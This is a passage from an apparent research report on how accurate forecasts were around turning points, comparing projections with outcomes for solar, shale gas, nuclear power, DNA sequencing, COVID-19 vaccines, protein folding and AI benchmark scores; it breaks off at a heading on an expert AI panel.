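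A flat projection is the same as the naive "no change" forecast, so it has no skill over it. It also did far worse than extrapolating the trend. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar electricity grew by an average of 44% a year over thirty years. Additions growing at that rate from 100 GW would have reached about 890 GW in 2024. That is too high, but the log error of −0.48 is less than a third the size of the IEA's.

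Forecasts can also be too high when they extend the trend for longer. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. In 2024 it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy.

The IEA's defence is that its scenarios show the consequences of stated policies and are not forecasts. If policy assumptions explained the low numbers, the scenarios with the strongest policies should have been about right or too high, but an evaluation summarised in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) concluded that even the most progressive scenarios since 1993 had vastly underestimated solar. The IEA also publishes five-year market forecasts, and these had historically been far too low as well, according to PV Tech's *Is the IEA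 continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019).

Commercial forecasters, who had no reason to assume frozen policies, made the same mistake. PV Tech reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 GW of installations in 2021. It later raised that forecast to between 160 and 209 GW. Another firm, Wood Mackenzie, expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW in the period to 2024, which gives a log error of about 1.5 for that year. So the IEA's defence explains little of its error, though its forecasts were not unusually bad.

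Koomey objected that the projections did not make sense even on their own assumptions. The main scenario assumed that governments would renew their support for solar when it expired, and solar had grown quickly under that kind of support. Panels also become 20–25% cheaper each time the total capacity ever made doubles. The world had about 500 GW of solar in 2018, so adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would have brought the total to 2,500 GW. That is 2.3 doublings, enough to cut costs by 40–50% without any increase in yearly sales. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

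### Solar costs

The relationship Koomey relied on is called Wright's law:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

A 20% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production corresponds to b = 0.32. At that rate, if cumulative production grows by 44% a year, costs fall by about 11% a year. If production stops growing, costs fall more slowly. A forecaster who underestimates installations will therefore overestimate costs, and in a model where high costs hold back installations, each error makes the other worse.

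This probably contributed to one of the largest misses on record. Governments study climate policy with integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, by nine teams that use these models, of the annual fall in solar system costs between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. At the average projected rate, costs in 2020 would have been 77% of their 2010 level. They were 20%, a log error of −1.36.

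A forecast of a steady 10% fall each year, roughly the long-run rate, would have had a log error of −0.57. That rate is partly based on data from the 2010s, which makes the trend forecast look slightly better. But Way and colleagues also point to a forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law and was far more accurate than any of the models.

Solar is a poor example of forecasting failing at a trend break, because its costs had been falling exponentially for decades and then fell somewhat faster. Modellers went wrong mainly by forecasting a slowdown that didn't come. Many built a "floor", or minimum cost, into their models, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

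Solar costs rose in the years before 2009 because materials had become expensive, and the long-term trend seemed to have broken. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) extended that trend anyway and forecast that household solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Industry experts also expected the rise to be brief, and they were right. Treating those few years as a new trend would have produced a much larger error than ignoring them.

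### Experts against cost models

Wright's law can forecast more accurately than a complicated energy model, but experts on the technology might still do better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this for six energy technologies. It compared actual costs in 2019 with probability ranges that experts had given in past surveys, and with ranges generated from simple cost models using data up to various past years.

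The experts' and models' ranges were both meant to contain the actual cost 90% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it much more often. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre. Both methods were usually too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six.

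The forecasts were for at most ten years ahead, and some experts' ranges did contain the outcome. The six results are also not independent, because the technologies shared a cause of surprise. Meng and colleagues took this cause to be widespread policy support, along with social and market forces. The experts' ranges for 2030 were again mostly narrower than the models' ranges, so the experts remain overconfident if the models' ranges are about right.

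Concern for their reputations may explain some of the experts' caution. The cost of solar fell 80% between 2010 and 2020, but an energy researcher named Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast a fall that large over ten years.

Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 leading wind energy specialists for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016). In a second survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the first survey had predicted, mainly because costs had fallen quickly in the intervening five years and they expected further advances. The revision was sensible, but its size after only five years shows that the original 35-year forecast was not very informative.

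The second survey also asked respondents for a low cost, with a 10% chance that the actual cost would be lower, and a high cost, with a 10% chance that it would be higher. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that costs would fall 54–64% by 2050 in the low case and could rise in the near term in the high case. Only the shorter-range parts of those forecasts can be scored any time soon.

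### Shale gas

Unlike solar costs, US natural gas production had a clear trend break. It had been roughly flat for years until around 2008, when companies became much better at extracting gas from shale, a dense rock, by drilling sideways through it and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid.

The table compares forecasts from old editions of the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* for a year before the boom and a year during it. The figures for the 1990s editions come from EIA's *Natural Gas Production, Projected vs. Actual*, and those for the last pre-boom edition in the table come from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030* (2005). All figures are in trillion cubic feet.

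| Edition | Production in 2005 | Production in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21.25 | 23.81 |
| 1997 | 22.66 | 25.03 |
| 1998 | 22.25 | 25.34 |
| 2006 | 18.14 (estimate) | 19.13 |
| Actual | about 18.1 | about 24.0 |

The 2006 edition's forecast of gas production missed the boom, with a log error of 0.23 for 2012. The 1997 edition's forecast for 2005, over a similar horizon but without a boom, had an error of the same size in the opposite direction (−0.23). On the horizon test, then, the accuracy of gas production forecasts did not collapse at the break.

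The 1996 edition's forecast of gas production in 2012 was almost perfect, but only by luck. The EIA had expected steady growth. Instead, production stagnated and then rose sharply to about the level that steady growth would have reached. Anyone who scored only the 2012 figures would conclude that forecasters understood gas better in 1996 than in 2005.

Forecasts of net imports did much worse. The 2006 edition forecast net imports of 4.86 trillion cubic feet in 2012, and the actual figure was about 1.5. The log error was −1.18, compared with −0.82 for assuming no change from 2005. Net imports are the small difference between consumption and production, so a moderate error in forecasting production can cause a much larger percentage error in net imports. Production was 4.9 trillion cubic feet higher than forecast, which was a quarter of forecast production but about as much as all the net imports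 the EIA had expected.

Forecasts of natural gas prices were wrong in both directions. Frontier Group's *The Uncertainty of Forecasts* notes that the EIA's 2002 outlook projected that power companies would pay $3 to $4 per thousand cubic feet until 2010. They paid more than $6 from late 2002 to early 2009, and at times more than $12. After the shale boom began, prices were generally lower than projected, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026).

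The retrospective also shows that the shale boom affected the accuracy of some projections more than others. Coal use fell faster than projected because cheap gas displaced coal. Electricity prices stayed close to the projections because cheaper fuel offset higher investment and compliance costs.

Like the IEA, the EIA says its projections are not statements of what will happen. This partly excuses its errors on wind and solar, because its main case assumed that tax credits would expire on schedule and Congress kept extending them. It does not excuse the EIA's underestimates of shale gas production, which the agency attributes mainly to better drilling. In some years, production exceeded even the case that assumed unusually abundant gas and faster progress.

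### Ranges built from past errors

Forecasters who cannot see a break coming may still be able to estimate how wrong their forecasts might be. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this on 18 quantities from the EIA's outlooks of 2003 to 2014. On average, only 14% of outcomes fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. The EIA attaches no probability to that range, but anyone who relied on it to contain the outcome would usually have been wrong.

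"No change" beat the EIA's main case on 10 of the 18 quantities, partly because the period included another kind of break, in which quantities that had long been growing, such as electricity sales, went flat. "No change" therefore did well on energy demand in roughly the same years that it did terribly on solar installations, so neither naive rule is safe for energy in general.

Kaack and colleagues set ranges using the errors of past outlooks. They calculated the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon and put a bell curve of that width around the new forecast. For example, if past five-year forecasts of a price had log errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 80% range would run from about half the new forecast to nearly twice it. They scored the ranges on being narrow as well as on being in the right place, and the bell curves beat the scenarios for almost all of the quantities.

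This is encouraging because the method started from errors made up to 2002 and was tested on outcomes that included the shale boom. Ordinary errors had been large enough that ranges based on them gave some protection against a break. Kaack and colleagues also tried shifting each forecast to correct for past bias, which usually made it worse. As the gas figures show, past EIA forecasts that were too high did not mean later ones would be too high as well. However, the study had only about thirty years of outlooks, and a larger break than shale could still push outcomes outside ranges built this way.

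### Nuclear power

Forecasters had greatly overestimated nuclear power before they underestimated solar. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350 GW. The log error of that forecast is between −2.3 and −2.7. Assuming no change from the roughly 60 GW of 1974 would have given a smaller error, 1.8.

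Growth rates alone would not have distinguished nuclear power from solar. Way and colleagues note that solar, wind and batteries have recently spread at rates similar to nuclear power's in the 1970s, but nuclear power then levelled off while solar kept growing. One difference they point to is that solar became steadily cheaper as it spread, while nuclear power became more expensive. A forecaster in 1974 who checked whether each new reactor was cheaper than the last would have had reason to doubt the official figures, though perhaps too little data to be confident.

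Energy forecasters expected rapid growth to continue for nuclear power but not for solar. These opposite errors also count against the idea that forecasters are simply too conservative. However, two of the field's most famous misses are not enough to show that they overcorrected.

### After the new trend was visible

Solar's rapid growth was obvious by the late 2010s, so forecast errors should have shrunk. The IEA corrected the level of its projections every year but was much slower to correct the growth rate. Clements and Hendry's account of forecast failure implies that errors recur until the forecaster corrects the growth rate too.

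The IEA's latest projections start from a far higher level but are still nearly flat. The October 2025 figures below come from pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), and those from the 2025 *Outlook* come from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. PV Tech gives the total for November 2026, which averages 600 GW a year if it covers six years or 720 GW a year if it covers five.

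| IEA publication | Projected solar additions |
|---|---|
| *Outlook*, 2018 (main scenario) | Falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 |
| Five-year forecast, October 2025 | Nearly 600 GW in 2025, close to 700 GW in 2030 |
| *Outlook*, 2025 (two scenarios) | 540 to 650 GW a year on average to 2035 |
| Five-year forecast, November 2026 | 3,600 GW in total for 2026–2031 |

The IEA may be right this time. In October 2025 it cited policy changes in China and the United States as reasons to expect a slowdown between 2026 and 2028. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, also calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. But the timing is much harder to predict, and forecasters who expected growth to slow immediately were wrong for a long time.

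*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) finds that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries. Wright's law did better in hindcasts by Way and colleagues, where most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. However, those hindcasts used the actual number of installations in later years, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* had to assume future production for its own solar forecast. It assumed that cumulative production would grow by 32% a year, and acknowledged that most experts expected slower growth.

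Wind power will test whether forecasters can predict a slowdown in falling costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building a wind farm into the turbine, which has become about 4% cheaper each year, and everything else, such as installation and permits, which has not become cheaper in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. They therefore expect wind power to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. For solar, both parts have been falling by 12% a year, and they expect a cost of about $8 in 2050, or $12 to $15 if installations slow down.

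Farmer was also among the researchers who criticised modellers in 2022 for assuming cost floors without evidence. The wind floor does come from data, but it assumes that a flat trend will stay flat, and offshore wind has already fallen short of forecasters' expectations for other reasons. In *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, the IEA cut its outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter in a single year, citing policy changes, supply bottlenecks and rising costs.

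## What happened to forecasts around turning points in biotechnology?

Biotechnology has no equivalent of the energy agencies' yearly outlooks, so it has far fewer scored forecasts. DNA sequencing has good cost data but only one clear, dated target. Many forecasts about COVID-19 vaccines survive, but they date from the same few months and cover the same few events, so they are closer to one test than to dozens. Outcomes for protein structures are well measured, but forecasts are scarce. Most of the dated predictions about cultured meat came from companies hoping to sell it.

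### DNA sequencing

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical letters in its DNA, about three billion pairs in humans. The historian Joseph November puts the cost at $100 million in 2001, about $10 million in 2007 and just over $2,000 in 2015. From 2001 to 2007 the cost fell by about 32% a year, close to the 29% expected from Moore's law if it halved costs every two years. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracks costs at the sequencing centres it funds, dates the break from this trend to January 2008, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines. In September 2010 NHGRI announced that the cost had fallen below $40,000.

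Extending the old trend would have badly overestimated the cost of sequencing a genome in 2010. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *NHGRI awards grants to research ways to reduce DNA sequencing costs* reported that, before the break, costs had fallen more than 50-fold in a decade, or about 32% a year, and a genome still cost about $10 million. Continuing at that rate from $10 million in 2004 gives a forecast of about $960,000 for 2010, with a log error of −3.2. Farmer and Lafond's basic formula gives a typical error at six years of 0.5 for a technology with 10% yearly scatter and 1.5 for one with 30%, so the six-year horizon does not explain the miss.

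A trend forecast made in 2007 does even worse, despite looking only three years ahead. NHGRI put the cost that year at up to $5 million. At the old rate of decline, it would have fallen to about $1.5 million by 2010, which gives a log error of −3.7. Costs had been falling more slowly than usual just before they collapsed.

NHGRI itself did much better. Its *$1,000 Genome Program* grew out of concept papers discussed in May 2003. In October 2004, NHGRI announced grants to 11 teams whose technologies "are expected" to sequence a genome for about $100,000 within five years, and to seven more groups working towards $1,000 in the longer term. Comparing the 2009 target with the 2010 cost makes the target look worse than it was, but the log error is still only −0.9, a skill of about 70% over the old trend.

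It is debatable whether this counts as forecasting the break. The $100,000 figure came with a date and the word "expected", so it seems fair to score it. The $1,000 figure was an aim without a deadline in the announcement. Costs fell below it between 2015 and 2022, when the institute's data show $525, according to DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. On the old trend that would have taken until about 2028. But one success cannot show that funders are good at foreseeing breaks, because a funder also works to meet its own target, much as the chip industry did with its roadmap, and because people have largely forgotten the programmes that aimed at a hundredfold improvement and got nowhere.

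Better evidence comes from August 2007, a few months before the break, when NHGRI wrote in *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster* that several technologies, some already on sale and others due within months, had great potential to deliver the hundredfold cost cut. The institute based that judgment on the machines rather than the cost curve, which gave no reason to expect a break. Someone following the machines could have seen it coming, at least shortly beforehand.

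The new pace did not last. Costs fell about fivefold a year between 2007 and 2010, and a forecaster who took that for the new trend would have expected a genome to cost $13 in 2015. The old 32% rate, restarted from $40,000, gives about $5,700, which is much closer to the actual cost of just over $2,000 (log errors of 5.0 and −1.0). From 2015 to 2022 costs fell only about 17% a year, slower than before the break. By AI Impacts' method, about twelve years' worth of progress had happened in three, a discontinuity of roughly nine years and just too small for its list. All these figures are approximate, because they mix round numbers from press releases with a data series that leaves out some of the sequencing centres' costs.

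### COVID-19 vaccines: the experts

A new vaccine usually takes about ten years to develop, and even the fast-tracked first Ebola vaccine took five, according to *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, within a year of the start of the pandemic.

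For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020), Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed 28 vaccine specialists in late June and early July 2020. The specialists had a median of 25 years' experience, and 20 worked in Canada. They gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones. The table shows the typical answers from McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*.

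| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

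Every milestone arrived around or before the typical "soonest" date. The survey attached no probabilities to its ranges, so their coverage can't strictly be tested, but anyone who had relied on them would have been wrong three times. All three misses come from expecting a trial to report later than it did. Each milestone came about four months before the best guess, but the experts were roughly right to expect six and a half months between the trial result and general availability.

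The experts' forecasts were also far more accurate than one based on historical precedent. A forecaster who assumed that a COVID-19 vaccine would take five years, as Ebola's did, would have expected it in early 2025, 54 months after the survey. The experts expected people at high risk to have a vaccine in about nine months, and it took five and a half. Their log error was −0.5, compared with −2.3 for the forecast based on Ebola, which gives them a skill of nearly 80%.

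Whether their expertise helped is less clear. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, compared the 28 experts' forecasts with those of about 2,000 members of the public in the United States and Canada. The median American expected general availability in August 2021 and the median Canadian in September, both slightly closer to the truth than the experts' median. Forecasts from the public varied widely, and 54% of their best guesses fell outside the experts' typical range. The experts' medians are rough too, because only 28 of the 72 experts invited replied. The experts did better on the science, giving a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked, compared with 55% among the public. The trial succeeded, so the Brier scores are 0.16 for the experts and 0.30 for the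 public.

Larger, less specialised surveys used vaguer questions. In May 2020, most of the more than 1,000 virus researchers in one survey thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, which the survey's report called very optimistic. The two candidates they rated most promising, from Oxford and Moderna, both succeeded. Yet they expected little from dexamethasone, a steroid that turned out to save lives. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey, 23% of doctors expected there would never be a useful vaccine.

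### COVID-19 vaccines: the crowds

Kane and colleagues ran their expert survey once, so it cannot show how quickly experts changed their minds. In *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu surveyed ten experts in fields such as virology and 11 forecasters from the top 1% on Metaculus every month from June to September 2020. About 14 of the 21 took part in a typical month. Participants gave probability distributions, which the researchers averaged with equal weights.

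In June the median forecast for approval in the United States or the European Union was May 2021, with an 80% range from November 2020 to August 2022. In July the median moved 25 days earlier. The August survey asked instead about emergency authorisation in the United States, and the median was February 2021. In September it was January 2021, with a range from October 2020 to November 2021. Because the question changed between July and August, some of the apparent updating may reflect the new wording rather than a change in forecasters' views. When the wording stayed the same, the median moved by less than a month between surveys.

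All four ranges contained the outcome. This is the best coverage in the vaccine record, but the June range was 21 months wide.

The group did worse at forecasting vaccine efficacy. In August, its median for the efficacy of a vaccine authorised in an emergency was 50%, but the first one had a reported efficacy of 95%. The group gave a 51% chance that efficacy would be 50% or lower, even though the FDA had named 50% as its threshold for approval. On treatments, its June median for the first drug to show a survival benefit was March 2021, but McAndrew and colleagues date the dexamethasone result to 17 July 2020, which was outside the forecast's 80% range.

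The published version of the study, *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (2022), compared 234 scores from 15 questions and found no significant difference between experts, trained forecasters and the averaged forecast. The source of a forecast explained about 0.5% of the variation in scores, and adding the differences between questions raised that to 43%. The questions clearly mattered much more than who answered them, although with so few people the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for one group.

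Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them when the United States would have distributed enough Covid-19 vaccine for 25 million people. On 25 May 2020 they gave a 9% chance that this would happen by the end of March 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say*. They thought it would more likely than not take until after September 2021. But the outcome of Good Judgment Open's *How many people will have been fully vaccinated against COVID-19* (2021) shows that between 105 and 115 million Americans were fully vaccinated by 30 April 2021, so the country must have distributed enough for 25 million well before the end of March. The 9% forecast has a Brier score of 0.83.

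Prediction markets leaned the same way. *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?* (Kahn, 2020) reported that in mid-July the odds of US approval of a vaccine in 2020 were slightly below one in three on Hypermind, a French market where 100 to 120 people had traded. The odds had been below one in five, and news that Moderna's vaccine produced antibodies in early tests had set off a flurry of trading. Kahn contrasted the markets with Pictet, an asset manager that had put the chance of a vaccine by the end of the year at 80%, and suggested that professional investors were misjudging the odds this time. If emergency authorisation counts as approval, Pictet's Brier score is 0.04 and Hypermind's about 0.45, though one correct forecast is weak evidence that Pictet forecasts well in general.

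The superforecasters revised their forecasts sharply. UnHerd (2020) gives their average probability of large-scale distribution by April 2021 as 5% in May, 70% in September and 98% in December. The revision was useful to anyone who checked in September, but its size counts against the May forecast, because a calibrated forecast should rarely move that far. If events rated at 70% happen 70% of the time, a forecast that correctly starts at 5% can reach 70% in at most 5/70 of cases, or about one in fourteen. This could have been one of those cases, but the experts, the markets and the McAndrew group were too pessimistic at the same time, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

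The UnHerd article suggests that forecasters may have relied too much on the usual vaccine timelines, which did not apply in a pandemic, and on experts who were trying not to raise hopes. Its writer had told friends in May that vaccines would probably be authorised by the end of the year. There were public reasons to expect faster progress: record funding, trials that ran several phases at once, and the fact that most patients cleared the virus, which suggested that a vaccine could work. The second explanation is weaker, since US officials were talking about early 2021 and the experts in the Kane survey were more cautious than those officials.

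Trusting official statements too much did hurt the superforecasters' accuracy on at least one other question. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviewed nine of the company's questions about reopening, such as when baseball would return and whether the Tokyo Olympics would go ahead. Eight scored below 0.2 on Brier's original scale (0.1 on the modern one). The exception was the question of when German football would readmit fans. The superforecasters had favoured the right answer since early July but moved away from it in August, when Chancellor Merkel ruled out a return. Fans were back in the stadiums in mid-September.

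Those are good scores for a period when many commentators didn't know what to expect. But Good Judgment had more than 40 questions about COVID-19 to choose from, including some on vaccines, and the vaccine question is not among the nine. Reopening was also a different kind of problem, because it depended mostly on decisions by governments and leagues with obvious financial motives.

Once regulators had authorised a vaccine, the forecasts became much better. On 11 January 2021, according to Good Judgment, the superforecasters gave a 77% chance that the United States would have distributed enough doses for 100 million people in April or May, and a 10% chance that it would do so in February or March. The country had passed that mark by 30 April, according to vaccination figures, so the April or May forecast was right unless deliveries had already reached it in late March. By January, the hard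 question of whether and when a vaccine would work had been answered, and only manufacturing and transport remained to be forecast.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested their methods every two years. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the chain a prediction puts in the right place.

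The best team's typical score on the hardest proteins, those without a known relative to copy from, was about 40 in 2016, after a decade of little progress. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020.

Extending the flat trend would have failed in 2018, but extending the new trend from there would have worked well. Adding another 19 points to the 2018 score gives 78 for 2020, a log error of 0.11, against 0.39 for a forecast of no change. The error is larger when measured by the distance left to a perfect score (13 points, against a forecast of 22), but the new trend still easily beats no change. In sequencing, by contrast, the burst was a poor guide to the following years, and nobody could have told the two cases apart from the first fast data point alone.

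Most evidence of what specialists expected comes from what they said afterwards. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who had spent his career studying the structures of large molecules, said in 2020 that AlphaFold's advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. As with AlexNet, this is good evidence of surprise, but it cannot be scored as a forecast. AlphaFold also needed no regulatory approval, so biologists could start using it as soon as DeepMind released the program and a large database of predicted structures in 2021.

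### Promises that ran late

Scientists must get a new treatment or food to work, regulators must allow it, and then manufacturers must be able to make it on a large scale at a price buyers can afford. A forecast can be right about one of these stages and off by decades about another.

Gene therapy, which treats a disease by adding or changing genes, took much longer to reach some stages than others. Doctors treated the first patient in an approved trial in 1990. French doctors reported a convincing success ten years later, in children with a severe immune deficiency, although some of the children later developed leukaemia. European regulators first approved a gene therapy in 2012, and US regulators first approved one for an inherited disease in 2017. The European product cost about a million dollars, and its maker withdrew it in 2017 because hardly anyone had bought it. Someone who predicted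 in 1990 that gene therapy would work in patients within ten years would have been right. A prediction that Europe would approve a product in that time would have been 12 years too early, and a prediction of wide use would have been wrong by much more.

In biotechnology, the closest thing to a scored list of forecasts covers cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells. In 2021, Dullaghan and Zhang, of the research group Rethink Priorities, reviewed 273 public predictions, most of them by companies. Of the 84 whose dates had passed, nine (11%) had come true. By comparison, Fye and colleagues found that 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were roughly on time. Companies that need investors have a reason to promise early dates. Still, the list is unusual because it includes forecasts of a turning point that did not happen.

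Cultured meat was held back by the difficulty of producing it cheaply in large amounts, not by the science, at least in the narrow sense. Researchers served a cultured burger in London in 2013, Singapore allowed the sale of cultured chicken in December 2020, and the United States followed in 2023. No government supported cultured meat the way governments supported COVID-19 vaccines. They paid for vaccine factories and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which is probably why scaling up production took only months.

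## How well did forecasters predict AI capabilities from 2021 to 2026?

Forecasters recorded their expectations about recent AI more carefully than those about vaccines or protein structures. Several groups gave probabilities in advance on questions with written rules, and many of the outcomes are now known. Most of the questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, so graders have little room to be lenient. But the same few advances raised scores on many benchmarks at once, so many wrong forecasts may reflect only one or two surprises.

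### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasting the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the record was 6.9%. His forecasters, recruited through Hypermind, expected the record to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. It reached 50.3%, he reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), so the forecast had a log error of 1.38.

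The forecasters also underestimated AI performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions from high school to professional level (57% forecast, 68% achieved). Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. AI did somewhat better than expected on a video benchmark, and somewhat worse at recognising images that researchers had altered to cause errors.

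The MATH miss was partly due to timing, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, the same forecast would have been too high, with a log error of −0.6, and "no change" would have been almost exactly right. With the actual closing date, the forecast had a skill of 31% over "no change". The longer-range forecast is a fairer test. The forecasters expected a score just over 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and AI reached that score three years early.

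Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the poor coverage but can't explain all of it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. They gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

Forecasts improved quickly after the jump. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the results of forecasts that Steinhardt published in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, and Steinhardt had given a 41% chance that it would be lower. He had given a 66% chance that the MMLU record would be lower than it turned out to be. Both are ordinary results for a calibrated forecaster. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, but the MMLU result again fell outside Hypermind's range. Two questions are too few to rank the forecasters, but they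 show that people who had noticed the jump could forecast the next year well.

AI questions may also be hard for reasons unrelated to any break. Open Philanthropy reviewed a Metaculus tournament about AI in which most questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The crowd narrowly beat chance and did worse than it usually does on Metaculus. Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that the crowd did worse on questions with a horizon of about two years than on those with a horizon of less than a year.

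### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI advances that later occurred.

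| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' predictions about it have a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' have a score of 0.84, both close to the worst possible.

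Part of the problem was keeping up with new results. Before the tournament's discussions, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. According to Steinhardt, they had failed to predict the jump to 50.3%, reported at about the time those first forecasts were due. The record passed 55% within a year.

How strongly four misses in the same direction count against the forecasters depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose each percentage in the table is the chance the forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. For a calibrated forecaster, such percentages would spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many questions. Four independent ones would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters' do, about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less, as the experts' do, about 4% of the time. If all four scores instead rise and fall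 together because the same language models produce them, the four questions amount to one, and the chances are about 10% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The true chances are somewhere in between, because the tests are related but not identical. Two of the four are in mathematics, and all four reward the same general improvement in language models.

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50, so the log errors are 0.51 and 0.76. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million, so the log errors are −3.5 and −4.1, among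 the largest for any technology forecast over so short a horizon.

Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or assuming the trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat predicting no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend. However, many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which made the simple rules more accurate. Their overall success doesn't show that they would have predicted the AI scores.

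*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues that knowing who predicts AI best over short periods would help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament so far, however, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks, so giving more weight to the more accurate participants would hardly change the group's overall view of those risks.

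### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

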